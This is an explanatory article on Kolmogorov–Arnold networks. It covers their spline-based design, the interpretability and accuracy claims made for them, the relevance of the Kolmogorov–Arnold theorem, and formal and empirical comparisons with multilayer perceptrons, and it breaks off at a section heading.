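# Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks and the Claim of Interpretability by Construction

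## What is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, and what was claimed for it?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is an artificial neural network that learns a one-variable function for each connection between nodes, where an ordinary network learns a single number. The nodes only add their inputs. The design is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who showed in the 1950s that one-variable functions and addition are enough to express any continuous function of several variables. In April 2024, Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *KAN* as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron, the standard building block of deep learning. They claimed that KANs are more accurate and that a person can read the trained network.

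A multilayer perceptron (MLP) arranges its nodes in layers, with a weighted connection from each node to every node in the next layer. A node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants but not the nonlinear function. An MLP with enough nodes can approximate practically any continuous function, but a scientist who trains one on measurements gets predictions and a large table of weights, not a formula.

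A KAN keeps the layers and the full set of connections and moves the nonlinearity. The value at node j of layer l+1 is

x_{l+1,j} = Σ_i φ_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})

where x_{l,i} is the value at node i of the layer before, and φ_{l,j,i} is the edge function, the learned one-variable function on the connection from node i to node j. There are no separate weights. A layer with two inputs and five outputs has ten edge functions, and a deeper network is a stack of such layers. The shape of a KAN is the list of its layer widths, so [2, 5, 1] means two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, with 2·5 + 5·1 = 15 edge functions in all. Every step is differentiable, which means that the usual training method for neural networks, backpropagation, works here too.

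### How an edge function works

To train a curve, a computer needs a finite list of numbers that determine it. In the original KAN, these numbers are the weights in a sum of B-splines, which are smooth bumps made of polynomial pieces. The bumps are placed on a grid that divides the input range into G equal intervals, where G is the grid size. For example, if the range runs from −1 to 1 and G = 5, each interval is 0.4 wide and six grid points mark their ends. The bumps overlap, and each is zero outside a short stretch of the range. They stay fixed during training, and only their weights change.

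The spline order k is the degree of the polynomial pieces. With k = 1, the bumps are triangles, and their weighted sum is a chain of straight segments that meet at the grid points. With k = 3, the usual choice, the pieces are cubic and join smoothly, and each bump spans four intervals. A grid of G intervals has G + k bumps, so a cubic edge function on five intervals has eight coefficients. Changing one coefficient changes the curve only where its bump is nonzero.

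The full edge function has a second ingredient:

φ(x) = w_b·SiLU(x) + w_s·Σ c_i B_i(x)

The B_i are the bumps and the c_i their coefficients. SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is a smooth function, close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The factors w_b and w_s scale the two parts, and training adjusts them too. When training starts, the spline part is close to zero, so nearly all the output comes from the SiLU term. This term is there to make training easier. Cubic splines stacked on cubic splines are locally polynomials of high degree, which cause numerical problems, and the SiLU term gives the network a simpler path. In the version of *KAN* published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small KANs with and without the term on the function exp(sin(πx) + y²). After ten steps, only the networks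 with SiLU had the right curves.

A spline's grid also has to cover the range of its inputs. This is easy for the first layer, because the data have a known range. The inputs to later layers are sums of other edge functions, and they shift as training changes those functions. If an input is 2.5 and the grid ends at 1, all the bumps are zero there and only the SiLU term responds. The software therefore updates the grids during training. In an example from the conference version, a grid with G = 5 starts on the range from −1 to 1, receives values between −3 and 3, and stretches to the points −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. A least-squares fit then recomputes the coefficients so that the new spline stays close to the old one. The stretched grid captures less detail, because each interval is now 1.2 wide instead of 0.4. An earlier attempt to normalise all values into a fixed range gave worse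 results.

A larger G lets the network fit finer detail but also raises the risk of fitting noise or gaps in the data. When Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on 1,000 points and refined the grid in stages, the error on fresh data fell until G was about 50 and then rose. They had expected it to start rising near G = 67, where the network's roughly 15·G parameters match the number of data points.

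### Multiplication by hand

Nodes that only add can still multiply. Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on the function f(x, y) = xy and removed the hidden nodes that contributed little, which left a [2, 2, 1] network with straight lines and parabolas on its edges. It uses the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Call the hidden nodes h₁ and h₂, and let x = 0.3 and y = 0.2:

| Edge | Function | Value |
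|---|---|---|
| x to h₁ | x | 0.3 |
| y to h₁ | y | 0.2 |
| x to h₂ | x² | 0.09 |
| y to h₂ | y² | 0.04 |
| h₁ to output | h₁²/2 | 0.125 |
| h₂ to output | −h₂/2 | −0.065 |

The first hidden node adds its two inputs to get h₁ = 0.5, and the second adds its two to get h₂ = 0.13. The output node adds 0.125 and −0.065 to get 0.06, which is 0.3 times 0.2. In a trained network, the six functions are splines very close to these lines and parabolas, so the network only approximates the product, and only within the range the grids cover.

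Even this small network has far more parameters than an MLP of the same shape. With G = 5 and k = 3, each of its six edges has eight spline coefficients and two size factors, for a total of 60 parameters, while the MLP has six weights and three constants. In general, a KAN with L layers of N nodes each needs on the order of N²L(G + k) parameters, against N²L for the MLP. Liu and colleagues answer that a KAN usually needs a much smaller N. Because the parameter count grows with N², a KAN with eight coefficients per edge has to be only about 2.8 times narrower than an equally deep MLP to match its parameter count. Whether a KAN that narrow performs as well depends on the task.

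### Earlier networks of this kind

Researchers had tried to build networks on Kolmogorov's result since at least the early 1990s, and others had trained spline-shaped nonlinearities. A similar network, *ExSpliNet* (2022), by Daniele Fakhoury, Emanuele Fakhoury and Hendrik Speleers, feeds one-variable B-spline functions into outer splines of several variables. Its subtitle already described it as "interpretable and expressive". Liu and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and describe their own contribution as a generalisation. Most earlier networks kept to the two layers and fixed width of the original theorem, and many could not use modern training methods. Defining the KAN layer separately allows a network to have any number of layers, of any width. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), a review by Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, therefore describes the design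 as "inspired—rather than dictated" by the theorem.

### The claims

The first claim is that "smaller KANs can achieve comparable or better accuracy than larger MLPs" when fitting functions. In the 2024 paper, KANs reached lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters on fifteen special functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions of two variables. On the Poisson equation, a differential equation, a two-layer KAN of width 10 was 100 times more accurate than a four-layer MLP of width 100, with about a hundredth of the parameters. The paper notes that the true solution there was a symbolic formula, the sort of function that suits a KAN. On a set of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network performed about equally on average, which is evidence against a general advantage. The paper attributes this result to the equations being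 too simple.

Liu and colleagues also claimed that KANs "possess faster neural scaling laws than MLPs". A scaling law describes how the error shrinks as a network grows, typically as the number of parameters to the power −α. For cubic splines they derived α = 4, so doubling the parameters would cut the error to a sixteenth. The derivation assumes that some set of smooth edge functions can together express the target. In the slides for their ICLR talk, they conceded that such functions may not exist, and that training may not find them even if they do.

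Another claim concerned continual learning, the ability to learn one task after another. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues argued that a KAN should retain the rest of what it has learned, since a data point affects only the few spline coefficients near it. They tested this by training a KAN and an MLP on a single curve with five peaks, shown one peak at a time. The KAN kept the earlier peaks, while the MLP lost them. Liu and colleagues call the example "extremely simple" and say it is unclear what "near" would mean when the inputs have many dimensions.

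According to the abstract, KANs "can be intuitively visualized and can easily interact with human users". The software draws the network as a diagram with a small plot of the learned curve on every edge and fades the curves that contribute little. A user can prune the faint parts, replace a curve with a named function such as a sine, retrain, and in good cases end up with a formula.

The last and most ambitious claim is that KANs are useful "collaborators" for scientists. The paper supports it with two examples, one from knot theory and one from the physics of disordered materials, and suggests that KANs could become a "foundation model for AI + Science". The examples showed that KANs help people "(re)discover" laws. The "(re)" is important, because after a search for relations among properties of knots, the paper reports that "we have not discovered anything new yet".

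Liu and colleagues were fairly open about the limits too. The abstract of their 2024 paper restricts the advantage in accuracy and interpretability to "small-scale AI + Science tasks", although their abstract on the website of an institute to which several of them belong makes the same claim without those words. They report that a KAN usually trains ten times slower than an MLP with the same number of parameters. They regard this as an engineering problem and advise anyone who needs fast training to use an MLP. The gap can be far wider when the two networks have the same shape. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a [784, 100, 10] KAN with G = 5 took 436 seconds to train and classified 98.2% of the test images correctly, while an MLP of that shape took 8 seconds and reached 97.9%.

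The paper's emphasis shifted from accuracy to interpretability between its two versions. The 2024 abstract begins with accuracy. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues recommend KANs "especially when interpretability is desired", present the readable edge functions and scientific examples first, and then introduce accuracy with "moreover". They add that interpretability had been their motivation from the start.

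In September 2024 Quanta Magazine repeated the claim of interpretability to the public, without a qualifier, in the headline *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*. The research literature was already growing quickly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (KAN)* (Ji, Hou and Zhang, 2024) had appeared three months after the field began. In May 2026 Noorizadegan and colleagues listed nine other surveys and more than fifty public code repositories, many for variants that replace the B-splines with another family of functions. Paper Digest, a service that ranks papers by influence, placed Liu and colleagues' paper third among those from ICLR 2025.

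### Interpretability by construction

Most research on the inside of neural networks starts with a model already trained by standard methods and probes it with separate tools. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the first one's internal activity into features people can name. Liu and colleagues call this kind of research passive. They call research active if it changes the architecture or the training to make the model itself readable. They count KANs as active work and describe both the model and its training method as "by design interpretable". Interpretability by construction is the claim that a person can understand the model from its own parts, without a separate explanation method.

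Soon after the proposal, Liu explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Philosophical thoughts on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. He describes an MLP as having simple "atoms", nodes that all apply the same fixed function, and getting its abilities from the complicated pattern of connections among them. A KAN's atoms are complicated learned curves, which it combines in simple ways. He compares the MLP to holism and the KAN to reductionism, and argues that science is closer to the KAN because it mostly explains things by taking them apart.

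By construction, every edge of a KAN is a curve that one can plot, but the construction doesn't guarantee that these curves combine in a simple way. Liu writes that with sparsification and pruning "we hope the computation graph to be simple", so simplicity depends on the training and the data. The multiplication network has six curves, while the [784, 100, 10] network for handwritten digits starts with 79,400, more than anyone will look at.

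A few clean curves also don't settle what a network is doing. The [2, 2, 1] diagram shows lines and parabolas, and a reader needs some algebra to recognise a product in them. Other KANs compute the same product with different curves. One of the same shape can use (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and if both inputs are positive, a [2, 1, 1] network can add their logarithms and take the exponential. Each diagram correctly describes its own network, but a reader who took the curves for facts about the data would draw different conclusions from each. Liu's follow-up, *KAN 2.0* (2024), simplifies this particular case by adding multiplication nodes, one of which does the job of two addition nodes.

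Liu has also been cautious about where KANs apply. In a note on the KAN software's download page, PyPI's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, he writes that he designed them with small examples from mathematics and physics in mind, and that they probably can't yet simply be plugged into other machine-learning systems. People kept asking him whether KANs would be the next generation of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. He replied that he had no good intuition about this, and that interpretability "can mean wildly different things for LLM and for science".

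## Does the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem justify the design?

The theorem behind the name covers every continuous function f of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, where n is at least 2. It gives an exact formula:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1}^{n} φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

All the functions on the right are continuous and have one variable. Each inner function φ_{q,p} takes one of the inputs, and each outer function Φ_q takes a sum of inner function outputs. For two inputs there are ten inner functions and five outer ones, the same layout as a [2, 5, 1] KAN.

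In the theorem, the inner functions do not depend on f. The same ten curves work for x + y, for xy and for a map of air pressure over Europe, and only the outer functions change. In a KAN, by contrast, training adjusts both the inner and outer functions to the data.

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

The theorem grew out of the thirteenth of 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. The problem concerned the equation x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, whose solution depends on the three coefficients a, b and c. Hilbert conjectured that no combination of continuous functions of two variables could express this solution.

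As Morris (2021) recounts in *Hilbert 13*, Kolmogorov proved in 1956 that any continuous function of more than three variables can be built from continuous functions of three. In 1957 his student Arnold reduced the three to two, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture after more than fifty years. Kolmogorov then reduced the number to one, with addition as the only operation that combines variables. In *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions*, Vitushkin (2004) described a stricter version of the problem, which asks only about algebraic functions, as still open.

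Some functions are easy to decompose. For example, sin(x + cos y) is already a one-variable function of a sum. Surprisingly, functions with no such pattern also have a decomposition.

### Why the inner functions are rough

In Morris's version of the theorem for two inputs, f(x, y) is the sum of five terms g(φ_k(x) + λφ_k(y)), where the φ_k are five inner functions, λ is a fixed irrational number and g is a single outer function.

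Each φ_k starts out as a staircase, flat on long steps and climbing in the short gaps between them. The five staircases have their gaps in different places, and every step has its own rational height. A step in x and a step in y from the same staircase define a rectangle on which φ_k(x) + λφ_k(y) is constant. Because λ is irrational, no other rectangle has the same sum, so g can assign that sum a small positive number if f is positive on the rectangle and a small negative one if f is negative. A point can fall into a gap in x for one staircase and a gap in y for another, but at least three of the five sums still identify rectangles containing the point, and their values of g outweigh the other two. With n inputs, up to n staircases can fail, which is why the formula has 2n + 1 terms, the smallest number that works for every f.

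One round of this leaves an error below 8/9 of the largest value of f. The next round treats that error as a new function and corrects it in the same way. After twenty rounds, the error is less than a tenth of the largest value of f, and the infinite sum of corrections equals f exactly.

Later rounds need finer rectangles, but the inner functions must stay the same throughout, so they have to act as staircases at every scale. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, compares them to the devil's staircase, a classical curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. Kolmogorov's construction repeatedly replaces each step with smaller steps and ends with a curve that rises everywhere and whose graph is a fractal.

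No proof of the theorem can reduce the number of variables without some loss of smoothness. In 1954, before the theorem existed, Anatoli Vitushkin had proved that some functions of n variables with r continuous derivatives are not compositions of functions of fewer variables that also have r continuous derivatives. As Poggio and Girosi (1989) explain in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, he measured a function's simplicity by dividing its smoothness, the number of continuous derivatives, by its number of variables. Compositions of functions with a higher ratio cannot express all the functions with a lower one. For example, functions of three variables with smoothness 3 have a ratio of 1, and one-variable functions with smoothness 2 have a ratio of 2, so compositions of the second kind cannot produce every function of the first.

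In the 1960s, Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved a still stronger result about inner functions fixed in advance. According to Lin and Pinkus (2021), in *Approximation of Multivariate Functions*, the functions that can be built from any finite set of continuously differentiable inner functions of x and y, using any continuous outer functions, are "nowhere dense" among the continuous ones. Most continuous functions therefore cannot even be approximated closely this way. However, Fridman showed in 1967 that the theorem's inner functions can be Lipschitz, meaning that their output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in input. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe this as the most regularity the theorem allows.

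### Irrelevant or relevant?

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that Kolmogorov's theorem could help to explain multilayer neural networks. Girosi and Poggio replied in 1989 with *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They made the same case at greater length in *Theory of Networks*, where they call an exact representation "hopeless".

They object first to the roughness of the functions. A network that learns from examples must give similar answers for similar inputs, or it can't generalise or tolerate noise. Rough functions also take more memory to store, since they need more binary digits for the same accuracy, and a computer with finite precision would reproduce them badly.

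Poggio and Girosi's other objection would stand even if the functions were smooth. They take learning to mean adjusting a limited set of parameters in units whose form is fixed. The outer function g in Kolmogorov's formula has no fixed form, because it depends entirely on the function f being represented. Describing g takes at least as many bits as describing f, so learning g is no easier than learning f.

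Kurkova accepts both points about the exact formula and settles for an approximation. Mathematicians usually build rough functions as limits of smooth ones, so one can stop the construction early. At any finite stage, the proof only needs functions with prescribed values on finitely many intervals. Sums of shifted S-shaped curves, the standard units of neural networks at the time, can approximate such functions as closely as desired. A network with two hidden layers, smooth units and ordinary parameters can therefore approximate any continuous function.

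As she acknowledges, others had by then proved that one hidden layer is enough. She argues that their proofs give little idea of how to construct the approximation, whereas hers leads to a count of units. The first hidden layer has nm(m + 1) units and the second has m²(m + 1)ⁿ, where m grows with the accuracy required and with how fast f varies. For m = 10, the second layer has 12,100 units with two inputs and about 1.5 million with four.

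The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Girosi and Poggio wrote about exact representation and explicitly left approximation open. Kurkova showed that the proof yields a real network, but by her count the network needs a very large number of units to capture the complexity of f, which supports Girosi and Poggio's second objection.

### A version made of digits

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, found a much simpler representation by dropping the requirement that the functions be continuous. The representation interleaves the digits of the inputs. If x = 0.27 and y = 0.85, the inner functions space out the digits, and their weighted sum is 0.2875. This number contains both inputs, so a single outer function can recover them and return f(x, y).

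The outer function g can jump even when f is simple. The address 0.5 belongs to the point (0.5, 0), while 0.4999… belongs to (0.5, 1), at the opposite edge of the square. Schmidt-Hieber avoids this by writing the inputs in binary, doubling every digit and reading the result in base 3. This leaves gaps between the addresses of distant points, so g is continuous on the remaining addresses whenever f is continuous. But g can still vary quickly. For f(x, y) = y, two addresses less than 0.003 apart can give values 0.125 apart. The method also does no better when f has many derivatives, and the inner function now has jumps.

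A deep network can approximate that inner function efficiently. It checks whether the input is at least 1/2, which gives the first binary digit, then subtracts the digit's contribution, doubles the remainder and repeats, using a few ReLU units each time. Reading K digits from each of d inputs takes on the order of Kd parameters, while the outer function needs about 2^{Kd}. For functions with little smoothness, this matches the best possible trade-off between size and accuracy.

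Schmidt-Hieber concludes that the theorem resembles a deep network in which most layers compute the inner function, rather than a network with two hidden layers. Only the last layer's weights depend on the target function f. His network is an ordinary MLP with ReLU units, so even a close reading of the theorem gives no particular reason to put learnable curves on the edges.

### From the theorem to the 2024 design

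Liu and colleagues write that the theorem was "basically sentenced to death in machine learning" because its one-variable functions can be fractal. Their KANs depart from the theorem in that they can have any number of layers, use smooth edge functions, and only approximate the target function.

The theorem covers only the shape [n, 2n+1, 1]. Its formula is exact at that depth, so it gives no reason to add a layer, and Liu and colleagues say they know of no generalised theorem for deeper KANs. They got the idea of stacking layers from MLPs. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes a deep KAN as an iteration of the theorem's two-stage construction. This describes the resemblance accurately but doesn't derive the deeper network from the theorem.

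By Kurkova's argument, an [n, 2n+1, 1] KAN with smooth edge functions can in principle approximate any continuous function. But the edge functions must become more jagged as the required error shrinks, so splines need finer grids. Liu and colleagues accordingly call this shape too simple to work in practice with smooth splines.

Their defence is about which functions people actually meet. Most functions "in science and daily life", they argue, are smooth and have a sparse compositional structure, meaning that they are built in stages from parts that each involve few variables. They compare this to the attitude of physicists, who care more about typical cases than worst cases. Their example is

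f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN can represent f exactly with smooth functions. The first layer squares the inputs and adds them in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third takes the exponential. Seven of the network's eleven edges carry these functions, and the other four are zero. The theorem's two-layer shape for four inputs, [4, 9, 1], has 45 edges, and Liu and colleagues suspect that no two-layer KAN with smooth functions can represent f.

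This is a good argument for depth, but depth doesn't remove Vitushkin's obstacle, which applies to compositions of any length. Some smooth functions therefore have no smooth KAN representation at any depth, and the case for KANs depends on the empirical assumption that such functions are rare in practice.

Poggio, one of the theorem's critics in 1989, has since worked on sparse composition. Slides from the Poggio Lab's *Approximation theory* state that a deep, compositionally sparse network can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, without the rapid growth in size that usually comes with many inputs. That supports the second half of Liu and colleagues' reply. But the result applies to deep sparse networks in general, whose parts may each have several variables, so it would support using a suitably sparse MLP as much as a KAN.

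The 2024 KAN paper also quotes the theorem loosely. It says that addition is "the only true multivariate function", since every other function reduces to sums and one-variable functions. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, objects that Kolmogorov's theorem covers only continuous functions, and division, for example, is not continuous. The remark is true, but only because of a later theorem by Ismailov that extends the formula to discontinuous functions.

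He also objects to papers that state the theorem for any "bounded domain", a phrase Liu and colleagues also use. The original proof requires a domain that includes its boundary. The function 1/(xy) is continuous inside the unit square but grows without limit towards two of its edges, so the original theorem doesn't apply to it. The later theorem covers this case too. Neither correction affects how a KAN works, because the network doesn't implement the theorem.

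### A more hopeful reading of the proof

The mathematician Michael Freedman agrees with the critics that the theorem's functions "appear impossible to train". In *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning* (Freedman, 2024), he argues that the debate has focused too much on the theorem's statement and too little on its proof. He is struck by how the proof divides the work between the layers. The first layer does not depend on f. It gives the data a fine texture of steps, which makes it possible to solve for the outer function afterwards.

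The texture shows up in how the hidden nodes respond to small changes in the input. With two inputs and five hidden nodes, a small change moves at most two of the nodes at almost every point, because the others are on flat steps, so at most one of the ten pairs of hidden nodes responds to both inputs independently. Freedman calls this pattern "minor concentration", after the small determinants (minors) that measure it. He proposes looking for it in trained networks, and encouraging or suppressing it during training to see whether learning speeds up. He cautions that real networks may spread information over many nodes, which would hide the pattern.

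In *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025) ask whether the construction still works if an adversary distorts the hidden values by a continuous, reversible map before the network adds them up. The outer function can be changed to compensate, but the inner functions cannot. Dzhenzher and Freedman prove that, for any countable list of distortions (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a single set of inner functions works for every distortion on the list. The question remains open for continuous families of distortions, even simple shifts of the hidden values, because the outer functions may become steeper without limit as the distortion varies.

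The order of operations matters because an adversary who acts after the addition can choose a distortion that undoes the first layer, leaving the network with only a sum g₁(x) + g₂(y). No such sum equals xy at all four points (±1, ±1).

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Stability for Discontinuous Functions* (Dzhenzher, September 2026) extends the result to discontinuous and unbounded functions and presents it as a mathematical foundation for the robustness of KANs. That claim is too strong, because the theorem lets someone who knows the exact distortion replace the outer function, whereas a trained KAN under attack keeps the outer functions it has. The proof also gives no method for finding the replacement.

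### What the theorem implies about readability

Suppose someone built the theorem's network for a particular f and plotted every curve. The inner curves would be the same for any other f, so they would contain no information about this one. Everything specific to f would be in the outer functions, whose horizontal axis would be an address, like the 0.2875 in the digit example. No single plot would show a physicist how the output depends on temperature.

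Smooth curves would not necessarily make the network easier to interpret. Ismailov describes an infinitely differentiable function that contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, one after another along the number line. Shifting the function selects one of these polynomials. A network with the theorem's structure can approximate any continuous function using only shifted and rescaled copies of this one curve. Every edge would then have a smooth plot, but the plot would in effect only identify which polynomial had been selected.

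The [4, 2, 1, 1] network is readable because its target was a short composition of familiar functions, and the network has an edge for each of them. The theorem holds for all continuous functions, so a scientist cannot use it to identify which ones have this structure.

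## Is a KAN really different from a multilayer perceptron?

If the theorem doesn't set KANs apart from other networks, the difference must lie in the architecture and how it trains. Some readers doubted that there was much difference. One of them, wecacuee, had written a review of the KAN paper and called it "more hype than substance" in a comment on a May 2024 post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. The main objection was that KANs are just MLPs with splines as the activation function, the nonlinear function in each layer. wecacuee added that the paper hardly uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, that MLPs also have learnable activation functions under some definitions, and that if KANs could avoid the usual growth in size with the number of inputs, MLPs could too.

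The objection about splines is largely correct, as a little algebra shows.

### Rewriting a KAN layer

Leave out the SiLU term for now, and suppose that all the edges leaving a node use the same grid. Each edge function is then a weighted sum of the same fixed bumps B_m, and the value at node j of the next layer is

x'_j = Σ_i Σ_m c_{j,i,m} B_m(x_i)

The layer first replaces each input x_i with G + k numbers, the heights of the bumps at x_i. It then multiplies these numbers by the coefficients and adds up the products, which is an ordinary linear map. In the first layer of a [2, 5, 1] KAN with G = 5 and k = 3, the two inputs become 16 numbers, and a table of 5 × 16 = 80 weights turns them into five node values.

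An MLP layer normally applies its weights first and its nonlinearity second. But linear and nonlinear steps alternate throughout the network, so one can equally well group each nonlinearity with the weights that follow it. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, write the two layers this way:

KAN: [A ∗ Spline(1xᵀ)]1

MLP: [A ∗ σ(1xᵀ)]1

Here 1xᵀ is a matrix with a copy of the inputs in every row, A is a matrix of weights, ∗ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and multiplying by the final 1 sums each row. The only difference is that σ applies the same fixed function to every entry, while Spline applies a separate learned curve to each.

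The KAN layer does have a distinctive geometry. A ReLU unit that receives a weighted sum of x and y bends along a line that can run in any direction in the plane. Actor, Southworth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* that a KAN's first layer bends only where a single input crosses a grid point, so it divides the plane into rectangles. The network needs a second layer to bend along a diagonal.

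Whether a KAN outperforms an MLP depends partly on the function being learned. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained KANs and MLPs on sums of squares with 16 inputs. When each square involved a single input, KANs of moderate size had much lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. When each square involved a weighted sum of several inputs, the advantage shrank sharply, and at the smallest sizes the MLPs were generally better. At the largest size tested, KANs did better on all these functions.

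### Conversion with straight pieces

The equivalence is easiest to see when the edge functions consist of straight segments (k = 1). Any such function has the form

φ(x) = a₀ + a₁x + Σ_j α_j ReLU(x − b_j)

where a₁ is the slope of the first segment, the b_j are the points where the slope changes, and each α_j is the size of the change. For example, a tent on the interval from 0 to 1, with its peak at 0.5, is 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5). The first term climbs with slope 2 and reaches 1 at the peak. There the second term changes the slope by −4, to −2, which brings the function back to 0 at x = 1.

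*Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) uses this formula to convert entire KANs to ReLU networks, replacing each edge function with a group of ReLU units, one per segment. A layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 edges, so with five segments per edge, a KAN of width 10 becomes a ReLU network of width 500.

Most of the possible connections in the wider network are absent, and Schoots and colleagues count no more non-zero parameters in it than in the KAN. Their count treats the sum at each node as a separate linear step. A standard ReLU network merges that step into the next layer's weights, so each of the 500 units has its own connection to each of the 50 units that feed its node. This gives 25,000 non-zero weights between two such layers, while a KAN layer has 1,000 parameters.

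Converting a ReLU network into a KAN increases its size less than the reverse conversion does. The first layer's weights become straight-line edge functions, and each weight w in later layers becomes the function w·ReLU(x). The KAN has the same width and number of layers, and Schoots and colleagues count only four extra parameters per neuron.

Schoots and colleagues also compare how finely KANs and multilayer perceptrons can divide up their inputs. A network built from straight segments splits its input space into regions and is linear within each one. They derive an upper bound on the number of regions for a KAN that is much higher, per parameter, than the known bound for ReLU networks. They conclude that KANs can represent a finer division with fewer parameters.

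But their bound is very loose. For the first layer of a [2, 5, 1] KAN with five segments per edge, it allows 5¹⁰ regions, or nearly ten million. The five curves that share an input have at most 20 breakpoints between them, which cut that input's range into at most 21 intervals. With two inputs, the layer can have at most 21² = 441 regions. Their conversion preserves the function, so a sparse ReLU network can have exactly the same regions as the KAN.

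### Conversion with curved pieces

Ordinary ReLU networks can't reproduce cubic edge functions exactly, because they only produce straight segments. *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses MLPs with the activation max(0, x)ᵏ, known as ReLUᵏ. Three of its four authors also worked on the original KAN paper.

They prove that any such MLP with width W and L layers is also a KAN with width W, at most 2L layers and a grid size of only 2. One KAN layer represents each weight as a straight line, and the next applies the activation function. Two grid intervals are enough because the activation has a single breakpoint, at zero.

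In the other direction, a KAN can be rewritten as an MLP of width (G + 2k + 1)W². With W = 10 and k = 3, that width is 1,200 for G = 5 and 2,700 for G = 20. The number of parameters rises from order GW²L to order G²W⁴L, a factor of about GW², although the abstract mentions only the factor G. Wang and colleagues suggest that KANs with fine grids may therefore represent some functions more efficiently than MLPs.

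They show that an MLP needs this width if it uses one hidden layer for each KAN layer and every edge has its own grid. They don't know whether a deeper MLP could be smaller. Their count also includes zero weights. Ni and colleagues point to a way to convert a KAN into PowerMLP, an MLP-like relative, while keeping the number of non-zero parameters the same.

The conversion from KAN to MLP doesn't cover the SiLU term. SiLU is not piecewise polynomial, so no finite network of ReLUᵏ units can reproduce it exactly. This exception is narrow, because SiLU is a common activation function in MLPs, and an MLP with both SiLU and ReLUᵏ units can reproduce the full edge function.

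Ni and colleagues also applied the conversion to four functions from the original KAN paper. They constructed accurate spline KANs from the known formulas, without training, and converted them into MLPs with cubic ReLU units that computed the same functions. The MLPs were therefore as accurate as the KANs, though they had more parameters. This does not show whether training would find such MLPs.

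### The same functions, but different training

The strongest reply to wecacuee is that two networks that can compute the same functions can still learn very differently. Changing a B-spline coefficient affects the curve only locally, but changing a ReLU coefficient alters the slope everywhere to the right of its breakpoint. For example, a tent function needs only one B-spline bump, but the ReLU form needs three coefficients, 2, −4 and 2, which cancel out to keep the function at zero beyond x = 1.

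*Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (Southworth, Actor and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed linear map turns the B-spline coefficients of a KAN into the coefficients of the ReLU form, so the two versions have the same number of parameters and compute the same functions. But gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, takes different steps in each. With quadratic pieces and ten grid points, it adjusts the most jagged patterns, relative to the smoothest ones, about a million times more strongly in the B-spline version than in the ReLU version.

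Southworth and colleagues then trained networks on a coarse grid and refined the grid in stages. The B-spline networks became far more accurate, while the ReLU versions showed "effectively zero improvement" over the coarse grid.

This is related to spectral bias, the tendency of MLPs to learn the slow variations in a function long before the rapid ones. Wang and colleagues studied it by comparing how quickly training corrects different kinds of error. For a single KAN layer with d inputs, they prove that the fastest rate is at most Cd times the slowest, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on how fine the grid is. This excludes changes that don't affect the output, such as moving a constant from one edge to another. For a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer of n units, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates grows like n⁴, so doubling the width multiplies it by about 16.

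In one experiment, the target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. KANs with enough layers and fine enough grids learned all ten at nearly the same rate in 8,000 training steps. Even deep and wide MLPs had trouble with the higher frequencies after 80,000 steps.

In tests on random functions of two to four variables, MLPs fitted the smooth functions better and KANs fitted the rough ones better. MLPs with ReLUᵏ units did even worse than standard MLPs, although they can represent a spline KAN exactly. On the most complicated functions, the KANs overfitted, matching the training data but doing poorly on new data. Training on ten times as much data reduced the overfitting. Spectral bias is useful when the fine detail in the data is mostly noise, and harmful when the detail is part of the solution, as in many differential equations.

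The theorem covers only one layer and assumes that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. Successive values in a time series are usually correlated, and *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that this correlation reintroduces spectral bias.

### Learnable activations on the nodes

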